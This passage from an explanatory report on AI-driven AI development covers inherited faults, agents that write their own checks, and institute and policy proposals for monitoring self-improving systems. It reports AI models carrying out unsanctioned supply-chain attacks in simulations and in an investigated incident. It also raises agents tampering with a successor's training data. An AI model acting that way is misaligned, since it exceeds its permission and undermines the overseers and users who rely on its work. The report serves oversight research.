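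The argument doesn't fit inherited faults well, because nobody has to plant them and the model that writes the data may also inspect it. An AI agent working inside the development process can also act while the checks are running, and it may have written some of them. This possibility isn't wholly hypothetical. AISI's published summaries report that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and that Claude Mythos 5 pursued one during an incident that the institute investigated. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or other components that people rely on. Neither case involved poisoning a successor's training data, but an agent willing to carry out such attacks might also tamper with that data.

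### What the institutes ask of developers

AISI warns in its November primer that faster research could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It adds that each generation shapes the next more strongly as AI does more of the work. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) argues that risks now emerge during development, before a model reaches the public. The institute wants developers to help establish technical practices and controls that could later inform formal standards. It says it isn't trying to impose requirements, so for now its requests depend on companies' cooperation.

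The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a framework that would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would be more informative if companies also reported what share of deliberately planted, harmless faults their checks had caught.

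The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, is working out when a developer should have to act. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which began with a grant of $875,000, aims to set risk thresholds and design procedures for monitoring systems that can modify their own behaviour and for escalating concerns about them. It also aims to write guidance with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies. When IST announced the initiative, it said there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Until there are, each company has to decide for itself when its automated research needs more supervision.
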